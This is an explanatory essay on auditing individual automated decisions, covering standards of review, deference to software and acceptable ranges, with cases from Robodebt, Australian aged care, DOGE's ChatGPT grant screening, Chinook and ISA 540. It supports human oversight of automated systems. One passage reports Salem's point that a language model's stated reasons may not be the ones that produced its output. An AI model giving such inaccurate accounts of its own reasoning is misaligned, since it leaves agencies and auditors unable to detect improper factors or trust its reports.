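# Auditing individual automated decisions: how an independent auditor can tell whether a decision was acceptable

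## What does it mean to audit one automated decision?

Public agencies and companies use software to decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or an insurance payment, and which posts stay online. Software that makes or largely determines such decisions is a *decision system*. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards set beforehand. Most writing on the subject concerns audits of whole systems. Auditing one decision is a narrower task. Somebody disputes the decision, and an *independent auditor*, meaning a reviewer who neither built nor runs the system and has no stake in the finding, must judge whether it was acceptable.

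### Three kinds of decision system

Some decision systems apply fixed rules, which officials set and programmers translate into code. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a book on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of agencies automating eligibility for a benefit. Australia's Support at Home programme, which funds care for older people in their own homes, uses such a system. An assessor interviews the person and fills in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. Software then assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, using what the national audit office (ANAO) calls a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged care single assessment system*. An error of one level changes the funding by roughly 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The individual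 decision is the level that one person received on one date, together with the answers the assessor entered, because those answers determine the level.

Other systems compute a statistical score and compare it with a cut-off. For example, a lender can train a model on past borrowers' repayment histories to estimate a new applicant's risk of default. Suppose the estimate is 12% and the lender refuses everyone above 10%. The individual decision is the refusal, and it depends on the lender's choice of 10% as much as on the model's estimate. An auditor who examines only the model will therefore miss the lender's choice of cut-off.

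A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can read a whole file and return a summary, a classification or a recommendation. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a crude use of one in 2025, when two staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, fed descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). DOGE adopted the answers as its basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. Each decision consists of the question, the grant description, ChatGPT's answer and what the staff did with it, because the answer did not come from a coded rule or numerical threshold.

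A person may sign the result of any of these systems, but the signature alone does not show who decided. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from a forum of four British regulators, describes software as part of a wider "decision architecture" that may include human review. In Australia, a human delegate formally decides the funding level. But the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, show that the delegate must follow the methods in the rules, and that assessors should not use the override function to change a person's level, for example from 3 to 4. The trade site HelloCare (2026) noted in June that assessors can change what goes into the software but not the funding result. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human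 Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in October 2026 that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reported that a Senate committee has since called for a change in that law. Until Parliament changes it, an auditor looking for human judgement in an Australian funding level should examine the assessor's entries rather than the delegate's signature.

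In British asylum cases, an official is supposed to make the decision, and the Home Office uses a language model only to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The minister, Norris (2026), told Parliament in *Asylum* that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that a tool which generates new text can omit facts relevant to the decision. During a pilot, specialists removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete before anyone used them, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the rest, according to another ministerial answer, Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The Home Office evaluation found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, though the pilots were small. These findings don't show whether the official who signed a particular refusal had read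 the transcript or only the summary, so the auditor has to find that out from the records of the case.

An individual decision is one outcome for one person or case at one time, together with all the human and automated steps that produced it. An organisation cannot easily disown the automated steps. In the grants case, a federal court held in May 2026 that the classifications were the government's own, although the government had argued that ChatGPT had merely supplied "context".

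### Why a good system can still decide a case wrongly

In a *system audit*, the auditor measures how often software errs across many cases and whether it errs more for one group than for another. Verma and colleagues cite a study by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was biased against defendants of colour. In a *decision audit*, the auditor judges one outcome. Good results in a system audit are weak evidence that a particular outcome was acceptable.

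A system's error rate gives an auditor only a starting estimate of whether a particular decision met the standard, and the overall rate can be a poor estimate. Suppose a system decides 10,000 applications a year and 99% of its decisions are acceptable, which leaves 100 that are not. If half of the people who received those 100 decisions complain, and so do 2% of the other 9,900, the agency receives 50 + 198 = 248 complaints, of which about one in five is justified. An auditor who opened one of those files and assumed a 1% chance of a bad decision would understate the chance by a factor of about twenty. Errors are also more common in unusual cases. If 60 of the 100 bad decisions affect a group of 300 applicants with a rare condition, that group's error rate is 20%, even though the rate for all applicants is 1%.

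A decision can also be acceptable without being accurate. A lender may refuse a borrower who would have repaid. The prediction was wrong, but the refusal may still be acceptable if the lender applied a lawful policy to correct facts. For home care, it is unclear what accuracy means, because nobody observes the true number of hours a person needs. In Australia, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate what support those people would need, and Hindustan Times found no public evidence that anyone had checked the resulting support levels against how people later fared.

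The Australian inquiries show how wide the gap is between the two sorts of audit. In April 2026 the Ombudsman was investigating complaints about the assessment tool but not the tool itself. Critics quoted in HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) thought this distinction close to absurd. His October report did examine the tool, and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. But EconoTimes reported that he did not check whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound or measure how often it erred. Someone who disputes her funding level can learn from the report that the safeguards were poor, but not whether her own level was right.

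### Criterion, evidence and finding

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) models its audits on financial auditing. The auditor works from criteria, which are conditions that somebody can verify or observe and that must all hold for the system to comply. The audit ends in a determination, such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment may end in an open-ended list of risks. The parts of this framework also apply to a single decision. The *criterion* is the law, policy or standard against which the auditor judges the decision. The *evidence* is whatever bears on whether the decision met the criterion: the case file, the *decision record* (what the organisation stored about the decision) and the results of any tests. The *finding* is the auditor's conclusion, based on that evidence, about whether the decision met the criterion, so a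 remark such as "this award seems harsh", which refers to no criterion, is not a finding.

Lam and colleagues want criteria that allow an unambiguous opinion. That requirement carries over less well to individual decisions, because many policies call for judgement, in words such as "enough help to live safely at home". No evidence will show that 22 hours of help is the single right amount. But the auditor can ask whether 22 hours falls within the *acceptable range*, the set of outcomes that the criterion and the evidence in the case can support, and that question can have a definite answer.

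The evidence an auditor can gather depends on their access to the system. *Black-box access* is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, without seeing how the system works inside. *White-box access* is the ability to inspect its code, its parameters (the numbers set during a model's training) or its internal computations. Laws and contracts determine which kind of access an auditor gets. Published information about a system does not always make up for a lack of access. According to EconoTimes, the Australian department published information about its classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman left open whether outsiders could use it to recreate an assessment result.

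An auditor reports a finding about a decision, but the decision stands until someone with authority changes it. In an appeal, by contrast, the person affected brings the case, and the body that hears it can usually change the outcome. Some 800 older Australians had asked for a review of their assessments by April 2026.

An audit also differs from an explanation, which gives the person affected reasons she can understand. Even a clear explanation may describe an unacceptable decision. Verma and colleagues make the same distinction for systems. They describe auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation, and say a system can have it without being easy to explain.

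A developer's own testing also differs from an audit of one decision, because the testers have a stake in the result and mostly test cases other than the disputed one. Outside reviewers help only with the questions they are asked to review. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed data from the 2023 trial of the Australian tool, which had produced 22,002 assessments. Its report, among the papers from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, covers whether the data were fit for building a classification system. Taylor Fry did not review the modelling, and its scope excluded whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

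### An invented case: 22 hours of home care

Mrs Lind is 81 and lives alone. She applies to her local agency for home care, and her application file holds four documents:

- an assessor's form from a home visit, with boxes for tasks such as washing, dressing and cooking
- a letter from her doctor about arthritis and poor balance
- a hospital discharge note about a fall at night, which happened nine days after the home visit
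- a note from her daughter, who cooks for her at weekends.

The agency's policy is to fund the help a person needs to live safely at home. It sets the minutes for common tasks and leaves the time for supervision to judgement. It forbids reducing help because of sex, ethnic origin or religion. A language model reads the person's file and proposes weekly hours with a short paragraph of reasons, and a caseworker accepts or changes the proposal. For Mrs Lind, the model proposes 22 hours and the caseworker accepts. Her award letter mentions "moderate needs" and "family support".

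She had asked for 30 hours. She complains that the 22 she got leave her alone every evening, that nobody can have read the discharge note, and that a man on her street with the same problem gets more hours.

### The four checks

The auditor first checks what the system took in against the file, and the file against Mrs Lind's actual circumstances. An entry can be literally true and still mislead. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a form, used to decide on a state-provided caregiver, that had a field for foot problems. The assessor entered none because the person was an amputee. Omissions are harder to spot. An inspector's report of April 2026 found that 8,000 automated decisions or letters from an American veterans' pension service left out favourable findings, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. For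 Mrs Lind, the auditor needs to know whether the discharge note was in the file when the model ran and whether its contents affected the proposal. The auditor should also ask whether a mistake could have changed the award. A misspelt street name would not change it, but if the policy allows 30 minutes a day for help with getting to bed and the system missed that need, the award is 3.5 hours a week short.

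The rule may be wrong even when the facts are right. Programmers make errors when they turn a policy into code, and when the policy is vague they may decide for themselves what it means. With a language model, the agency may put the policy in the instructions, but that does not guarantee that the model applied it. The auditor has to check which version of the policy was in force on the day, whether the proposal followed the set minutes, and whether the policy allows a daughter's weekend cooking to reduce the hours at all.

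A forbidden factor may also have influenced the result. In the grants case, the evidence of this was plain. ChatGPT had flagged one grant because the book it funded "explores a Black-led project", and DOGE had adopted such reasons as its own. Ascher calls such evidence extremely rare in constitutional litigation. Mrs Lind's remark about the man in her street raises little more than a suspicion that her sex affected the award, since his needs may differ from hers in ways she cannot see. If her sex did lower the award, the award breaches the policy, even if an impartial assessor could also have awarded 22 hours.

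The auditor then checks the judgement, chiefly how much supervision a woman with poor balance needs after a fall. Competent assessors will disagree about the number of hours. The auditor may therefore accept an outcome within the acceptable range even while preferring another, which is called *deference*. Or the auditor may decide the case afresh and compare the results, which is called *full re-analysis* (lawyers call it *de novo* review). Either way, this check has to come last, because the range depends on the facts and the rule. If the model never received the discharge note, the auditor must set the range with the fall included, and 22 hours may then lie outside it.

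## When should an auditor defer to a decision?

Courts review some questions more strictly than others, and lawyers call the degree of strictness the *standard of review*. The standard can determine the outcome. One judge might decide Mrs Lind's claim afresh and give her 26 hours. Another might ask only whether 22 hours was a reasonable award and leave it in place, and neither would have made a mistake. An auditor also has to choose how strictly to review a decision, and can borrow from the courts if the courts' reasons for deferring to people also apply to software.

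### How courts review officials

The strictest standard is full re-analysis. The Ninth Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court for the western United States, explains in its guide to standards of review that a court reviewing a question *de novo* must consider it as if nobody had decided it before. American appeal courts review questions of law, such as what a statute means, in this way. They defer more to the trial judge on facts. If the judge believed one witness over another, the appeal court overturns that finding only when it has a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge was mistaken.

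The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how courts review American federal agencies. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), courts accept an agency's findings of fact and its reasoning unless the decision lacks substantial evidence or is otherwise arbitrary or capricious. Evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could accept it as enough to support the conclusion, so when it could reasonably support either of two findings, the agency may choose between them. The arbitrary-or-capricious test concerns the agency's reasoning, which fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider or entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. How much weight each proper factor deserves is mostly for the agency to decide. Courts also used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, until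 the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024).

In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, explains that English judges ask whether the procedure was fair, whether the official stayed within the legal limits of the power, and whether the decision fell outside the range of reasonable responses. Lawyers call a decision outside that range unreasonable or irrational. The official must also have considered everything the law made relevant and nothing that it ruled out. Within those limits the choice belongs to the official, and judges do not ask whether it was the best one. The court seldom hears witnesses or orders disclosure of documents, and relies on the public authority's duty to explain the relevant facts fully.

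Canadian judges focus mainly on the reasons an official gave. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 *Vavilov* judgment, a reasonable decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible, a test the Federal Court restates in its immigration judgments. The judge reads the decision in light of the evidence and the person's submissions, and may find it unreasonable if the official misunderstood the evidence. But the judge must not reweigh the evidence, so an official may prefer one document to another if the reasons justify the preference.

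The deferential tests are less lenient than they sound. Suppose nobody at the agency considered Mrs Lind's fall. An English judge could say that the agency ignored a relevant consideration, an American judge that it missed an important aspect of the problem, and a Canadian judge that its reasons do not justify the award in light of the evidence. If the caseworker did consider the fall and thought it called for three extra hours rather than five, all three judges would probably uphold the award. Judges defer much more readily on how much weight an official gave a fact than on whether the official considered it.

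### Do the reasons for deference hold for a machine?

The main reason to defer to a decision is the decision-maker's expertise. Courts presume that an agency knows its field better than judges do, but that presumption makes no sense for software, so somebody has to measure how good its judgements are. Sales cites research in which doctors who used software to assess heart scans became more accurate. Home care has no true number of hours to measure against, but an agency could still compare a model's proposals with those of experienced assessors who had not seen the model's. If the two sets agree closely in cases like Mrs Lind's, the auditor has some reason to respect the model's judgement, which a purchase contract or a general benchmark score would not provide.

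An agency may lack the expertise that would justify deferring to it, as one in Arkansas admitted. In 2016 the state replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's home care with an algorithm, the one that cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Calo and Citron recount that officials admitted they did not understand the system. The agency and its partners also conceded in court that they had missed errors the claimants found, and that they often lacked the expertise to detect them. A court barred the agency from using the system.

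Deference also respects delegated authority. If a legislature gave a decision to a particular official, a reviewer who substitutes her own preference takes a power that belongs to that official. Sales warns that this authority may not extend to software, even where the law allows the official to delegate to another person. In his view, an official with discretion may lawfully use an automated system if she can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. Mrs Lind's caseworker had the authority to change the proposal. The auditor should give the caseworker's judgement some respect if the caseworker read the file and agreed with 22 hours, but not if the caseworker clicked "accept" without opening the file, because then nobody with authority exercised any judgement.

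Appeal courts defer to trial judges' findings of fact because trial judges see and hear the witnesses, according to the Ninth Circuit. The assessor who visited Mrs Lind was in a similar position and could watch her get out of a chair. The language model worked, at best, from the four documents in the file, which the auditor can also read, so first-hand contact with the evidence gives the auditor no reason to defer to the model.

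Deferring also saves time, which is a reason to do it no matter who made the decision. The agency in the earlier example received 248 complaints in a year, and deciding them all afresh at four hours each would take 992 hours. In child-abduction cases, the US Supreme Court counted faster appeals as an advantage of lenient review. But this reason is much weaker for facts and sums, since an auditor can check in minutes whether, for example, a discharge note was in the file.

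Consistency is another reason to defer. If one auditor raises an award from 22 hours to 24 and another leaves a similar award at 22, two people with the same needs get different help because different auditors reviewed their awards. Software may also apply a policy more evenly than a large staff can, which Sales counts among its benefits. However, a system that applies the policy wrongly will do so for everyone. English law does not let an authority pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases, and an auditor should not accept a wrong award just because a hundred other people received the same one.

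I think an auditor should also defer when the policy leaves a choice open. If the agency's policy and Mrs Lind's file support 22 hours as well as 24, the auditor has no criterion for calling 22 wrong. This reason doesn't depend on how good the decision-maker is, so it applies equally to a nurse, a committee or a language model, and it is the best reason for giving automated decisions any deference.

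### Can deferential review be adapted to algorithms?

Sales thinks it can, if courts keep the existing grounds of review but change how they gather evidence. Judges would admit more expert evidence about how a system works, let the parties' experts be questioned in court, and order disclosure of the code, under confidentiality if necessary. They would examine whether each input has a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, and which considerations it leaves out. If the authority cannot explain how the system contributed to the decision, he suggests, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to make it again. This would shift the risk of using an unexplainable system from the person affected, who usually bears it today, to the agency that bought the system.

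Others try to fit algorithms into existing American law. In *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, Leis (2023) aims to develop a standard for reviewing facts that an agency's AI finds in formal hearings. He expects courts to need one because they cannot evaluate an opaque system's reasoning as they now evaluate that of the officials who hear such cases. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, as summarised by Calo and Citron, argue that some uses of machine learning are compatible with existing law. Congress may hand power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Coglianese and Lehr say that a learning system always has such a principle, because its designers must give it a goal to maximise. They add that algorithms have no self-interest, so using one is unlike handing public power to a private company.

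Calo and Citron reply that this confuses a legal test with the reasons for having it. Courts let Congress delegate power to agencies, and defer to their decisions, because agencies can build expertise, respond to individual circumstances and use discretion. An agency that hands its decisions to a system it does not understand gives up those abilities and should not expect the same deference. Calo and Citron would still let agencies use the technology, but want them to choose tools that add to their expertise.

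I find Calo and Citron's argument convincing about what deference rests on, but less convincing about how agencies in general behave, because much of the evidence comes from litigation and systems that work well seldom end up in court. They acknowledge that it is hard to establish how far agencies are giving up their expertise. An auditor can ask whether the particular agency understood its system well enough to judge the output, without having to settle the question for agencies in general.

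In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026), Arvind Salem raises a different objection. When someone asks a model to explain its output, the reason it gives may not be the one that produced the output, a gap researchers have studied experimentally. American courts must set aside decisions that rest on improper factors, and an agency that cannot tell which factors a model used cannot know whether its own decision rests on an improper one. Salem compares this with pretext, where an official states a lawful reason to cover an unlawful one.

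People also give false reasons, so courts check that the agency followed proper procedures, as a rough substitute for knowing what the officials really thought. Salem argues that this substitute suits AI badly. Courts accept it for people because government cannot do without them, whereas an agency can choose not to use a model. Oaths, whistleblower protections and transparency laws also encourage officials to be honest, but they give a court no grounds to trust a model's stated reasons.

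Salem's objection is strongest for language models and other large learned systems. It is weak for a fixed-rule system whose code an auditor can read, because the code shows which rule produced the result. Even with a language model, the auditor can add up minutes or read a discharge note without knowing why the model proposed 22 hours. But the auditor cannot treat the paragraph of reasons attached to Mrs Lind's award as proof that the model weighed her needs or ignored her sex.

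### Deference check by check

It is better to choose a standard of review for each part of the decision. American courts do something similar. The Ninth Circuit explains that when a question mixes law and fact, the reviewing court should separate the two where it can and review each by its own standard. An auditor can do the same with the four checks on Mrs Lind's award, treating arithmetic as a separate item. I would give no deference on facts, arithmetic, law or forbidden grounds, and some deference on the judgement that remains.

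This rule allows less deference on facts than courts give trial judges and agencies. This is justified because no witnesses testified before the model, and the auditor can read everything it was given. The assessor, however, saw Mrs Lind in person, so if she recorded that Mrs Lind could not stand without holding the table, the auditor should take this seriously. Her record is still not conclusive, because a later document such as the discharge note may show that Mrs Lind's condition has changed. An auditor who cannot settle a fact from the file should say so rather than accept the system's version by default.

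An auditor has no reason to defer on arithmetic, because it involves no choice. If the policy sets 45 minutes a day for washing and dressing, a week comes to 5.25 hours. A proposal that counts 4.5 hours has left out a day. The proposal is wrong even if its total of 22 hours looks sensible, because the missing 45 minutes may have offset a generous allowance elsewhere that Mrs Lind was entitled to keep.

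The auditor should also interpret the policy independently, including whether it allows a daughter's weekend cooking to reduce the hours, because the model's reading has no authority. If the wording is unclear, the auditor should look for the agency's published interpretation, or ask the agency for one and check that it fits the text. The agency may have some freedom to interpret its own policy, but an interpretation that first appears in a model's output is not the agency's.

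An auditor also cannot defer on forbidden grounds, because an award inside the acceptable range still breaches the policy if the applicant received fewer hours because of her sex. The auditor cannot tell from the range whether that happened, for instance whether a man with the same file would have received 24 hours.

Less of the decision is left to judgement than first appears. Deciding how the night-time fall should affect the award involves a fact (what happened that night), a point of policy (whether the risk of a night-time fall counts towards the award) and a judgement (how many hours of supervision the risk justifies). The auditor should defer only on the judgement, and only if the number of hours falls within the acceptable range.

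How far the auditor should defer to the judgement depends on the agency's evidence. The auditor can accept a number near the edge of the range if the agency shows that the caseworker considered the fall, or that the model's proposals for similar people match those of experienced assessors. If the agency can show neither, I think the auditor should examine such a number more closely. A number well inside the range is still acceptable without this evidence, because the criterion gives no ground for rejecting it.

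An auditor can assess the facts, the set minutes and the supervision time separately, even though a language model does not work in separate steps and may produce "22 hours" without settling each one in turn. If the record has no breakdown, the auditor can use the policy to work out the hours for the set tasks, then compare the remaining hours with what supervision could reasonably require. An agency that wants deference on the remaining hours has good reason to record how it arrived at them.

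### Where deference stops: Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to claim back welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview. The scheme began with pilots in 2015, went online in full in September 2016 and ran in various forms for four years. Software compared the income employers reported to the tax office with the income recipients declared to the welfare department. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted an official to review the case by contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. The department reviewed about 20,000 such cases a year. Under Robodebt, if the recipient did not respond or could not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer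 had given, often a whole year. Wherever the average exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit, the department recorded an overpayment and claimed it back.

But the law based benefit on the income a person actually had in each fortnight. A hypothetical worker earns 26,000 dollars in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights at 2,000 dollars each, and claims benefit in the other 13, when she earns nothing. Dividing 26,000 by 26 gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The annual total and the division are both correct, but the result is wrong for every fortnight, and it shows 1,000 dollars of income in each fortnight when she had no work.

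Suppose the full benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. In each fortnight she didn't work, she was entitled to the full 500 dollars and received it. On the averaged income of 1,000 dollars, she seems entitled to only 100. The software therefore records an overpayment of 400 dollars a fortnight, or 5,200 over the 13 fortnights. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which brings the false debt to 5,720 dollars.

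An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have passed this debt, but the department made mistakes of fact and law. It had no evidence of what she earned in each fortnight, and it used an average where the statute required actual income. There was also no room for judgement, since she either earned 1,000 dollars in a given fortnight or did not. The same calculation would have given the right answer for someone paid 1,000 dollars every fortnight all year. In 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount over exactly the period the employer had declared. Such evidence would often have been hard to find. An expert who wrote a report for the Commission noted in a comment published by Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people who do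 not work standard full-time hours. This is a particular problem for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The department's lawyers defended averaging as a last resort for people who had not supplied their income details. But failing to reply proved very little, because the department wrote to addresses it already held, sometimes years after the person had stopped claiming. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some who did respond confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, and were not warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online process had debts based on averaged earnings, 99,404 people in all.

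Robodebt also shows why an auditor should not defer to an agency on whether its rules are lawful. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, the department that made welfare policy gave him a legal opinion supporting averaging. He pressed for earlier advice and received a 2014 opinion against it, with an explanation that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later found to be untrue. He decided not to question in his report whether the law allowed averaging, and wrote that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman had examined the rules built into the software, but an auditor also has to compare those rules with the statute. The Commission recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor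 and audit automated decisions.

Members of the tribunal that heard individual appeals had meanwhile set aside some of the debts, because an average could not by itself prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. In 2019 a recipient, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded, so the judge made the orders by consent, without a contested hearing. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the orders as saying there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned her income equally across 26 fortnights. The court therefore called the finding of a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. So the debt failed even the lenient test that courts apply to officials'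 judgements. According to the Commission, the government later repaid 746 million dollars to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of 1.751 billion dollars.

### What applicants had to prove in the Chinook cases

Robodebt applied a single formula to everyone, so one good case could expose it. Software errors are harder to show when an official signs each decision and nobody outside the agency knows what the software contributed. Canadian courts have dealt with this problem in a series of cases about Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications.

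*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that the immigration department describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that displays information from its case-management system and does not use AI, make decisions or recommend them. By that description, Chinook is not a decision system, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how courts would treat one. It can still affect an officer's work. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Administrative Law Matters, quotes a judge's account of two Chinook modules. One sorts details such as age and marital status into columns, and the other offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt.

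Applicants who challenged the tool itself lost. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision, and the judge held that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether anyone used AI. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant could not show that Chinook had caused the officer to miss a key consideration. The applicant in *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024) argued that the officer had decided too quickly and had given her and her relatives much the same reasons, and that this suggested software had done the officer's work. The judge called this speculation. The relatives had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying.

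*Pjetracaj* (2025) is the clearest statement of the requirement. An officer refused a man a temporary visa, doubting that he would leave Canada when it ran out. Canadian courts presume that an officer considered all the evidence, but the applicant argued that the use of Chinook removed this presumption. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the court found no evidence that the officer had used Chinook in his case, and said that even proven use would not raise a question of fairness or reasonableness without "clear evidence". An applicant therefore had to prove that the officer used the tool on the application and that this led to a particular error, such as overlooking an important document.

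That is difficult to prove from outside. Lawyers writing for Mondaq expect that applicants may have to hire technical experts and question the official. In *Mehrara* (2024), the applicants asked for the officer's working notes and the spreadsheet behind the decision. The judge refused because the case could be decided without them, but he warned that routinely deleting material generated by Chinook was not best practice. According to Administrative Law Matters, applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such technology.

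Applicants did better when they compared the officer's reasons with their own evidence instead of arguing about the software. The court overturned Mehrara's refusal because the officer doubted the logic of a study plan that the applicants had explained in detail, and did not say why the explanation was inadequate. Karas and Asadi describe two similar results from 2023. In *Safarian* the reasons were largely boilerplate and, on the facts, illogical. In *Khosravi* the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. Chinook had helped to process that file, but the judge did not find that it had caused the error.

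An auditor should not adopt the burden of proof from these cases. That burden settles who wins a lawsuit when a party lacks evidence, but an auditor can ask the agency for the evidence and, if the agency cannot supply it, report that the tool's influence is unknown. The auditor also should not extend the presumption that an officer considered everything to a language model, because that presumption rests on trust in a person who has a duty to read the file. Mrs Lind could not prove that the model overlooked her discharge note. But her award letter mentions "moderate needs" and "family support" but not a fall, and the approach in *Mehrara* would let the auditor start with that mismatch.

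## How is the acceptable range set?

An auditor who defers on matters of judgement needs to know where the acceptable range begins and ends. Mrs Lind's award of 22 hours is acceptable if her range starts at 21 hours, but not if it starts at 24. Financial auditors have the most developed method for setting such a range, because company accounts contain many figures that nobody can look up.

### Estimates in company accounts

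Suppose a company sells washing machines with a three-year warranty. Its accounts for this year must include the cost of future repairs, although most of the machines have not broken down yet. Accountants call such a figure an *accounting estimate*. An auditor cannot establish whether it is correct, so they ask whether it is reasonable under the accounting rules that apply to the company. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) revised its standard for auditing these estimates in 2018, as ISA 540 (Revised). The text appears in *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019), the version adopted by AASC, the Philippine standard-setter.

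The auditor must take at least one of three approaches. The first is to look at later events. If the company settles a lawsuit in February, the settlement is good evidence about the amount it set aside in December, as long as circumstances did not change in between. The second is to test how management made the estimate, by checking whether the method and assumptions were appropriate, whether the data were reliable and the arithmetic right, and how management chose its figure from the possible ones. The third is to make an independent estimate, either a single figure (a *point estimate*) or a range, and compare the company's figure with it.

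An independent estimate makes sense when the company's past estimates suggest that its process works badly, when its controls are weak, or when management overlooked an event that seems to contradict its figure. The auditor may use a different model, put new assumptions into the company's own model, or hire a specialist. IFAC's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, a flowchart of the three approaches, adds that if management has not dealt properly with the uncertainty in its figure, the auditor first asks it to do more work, and makes an independent estimate if the response is inadequate.

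These approaches also apply to Mrs Lind's award. Checking the facts, the rule and the arithmetic tests how the agency made the decision. If the agency overlooked an event because it didn't read a discharge note, the auditor would need to make an independent estimate. ISA 540 also lets an auditor build a range for only part of an estimate, which in Mrs Lind's case is the supervision time.

The auditor's range may contain only amounts that the evidence supports and that are reasonable under the accounting rules, so it is narrower than the range of possible outcomes. The repairs would cost nothing if no machine broke down, but no evidence would support a range that started at zero. The auditor does not need separate evidence for every amount, because in the text that AASC adopted, evidence that both ends are reasonable also supports the amounts between them. This inference can fail for home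 care. If Mrs Lind needs either a one-hour visit every evening or no evening visits, the evidence may support 7 hours a week or none, but it does not support 3.

Suppose the auditor's range for the repairs is 4 to 5 million dollars. If the company reports 4.1 million, its figure is acceptable, even if the auditor would have chosen 4.5 million. If it reports 3.7 million, the *misstatement* is 0.3 million, because the auditor measures from the nearest point of the range. If the evidence had supported a single figure of 4.5 million, the misstatement would have been 0.8 million. Measuring from the nearest point resolves the uncertainty in the company's favor, and would do the same for a care agency.

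The range can be wide, and in banking and insurance it may be several times *materiality*, the size of error that could influence people who rely on the accounts. ISA 540 permits this, but a wide range may indicate that the auditor needs more evidence about the amounts in it. It also makes the company's explanation of the uncertainty more important, because readers cannot otherwise tell how rough the figure is.

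### What auditors reported in 2026

In 2026 the IAASB reviewed how the standard was working and consulted auditors and others through its *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised) Survey*. Several replies concerned ranges. CPA Australia, a professional body, reported in its *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey* that auditors may find it difficult to decide when to build a range, how narrow to make it, and how to evaluate a difference between their own estimate and management's.

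The accounting network Grant Thornton supports letting auditors use a wide range in some cases. But its *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey* reported that auditors still struggle to evaluate misstatements in estimates, though less than under the previous standard. Grant Thornton also warned that allowing wide ranges could conflict with a proposed change to a related standard. Under that proposal, an auditor who compares a recorded figure with an expected one would have to set a limit on the difference that needs no further investigation, and the limit could not exceed a materiality threshold. An auditor could then be held to a strict limit in one kind of test but allowed a wide range in a very similar one.

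Grant Thornton wanted practical examples and no new rules. RSM International's *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey* (2026) took the same position, calling the standard fit for purpose and attributing most problems to the way auditors apply it. Firms that would have to follow stricter rules have a reason to prefer guidance, so their replies are better evidence of where auditors have difficulty than of whether the standard needs to change.

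KPMG (2026) asked for changes and identified a gap in ISA 540 that matters for automated decisions. The standard gives no guidance on what an auditor should do when a company uses an inappropriate method but still arrives at a figure inside the auditor's range. KPMG suggested that the accounts may then contain no material misstatement, but that the company's process probably has a weakness, which the auditor should report to the people who oversee the company.

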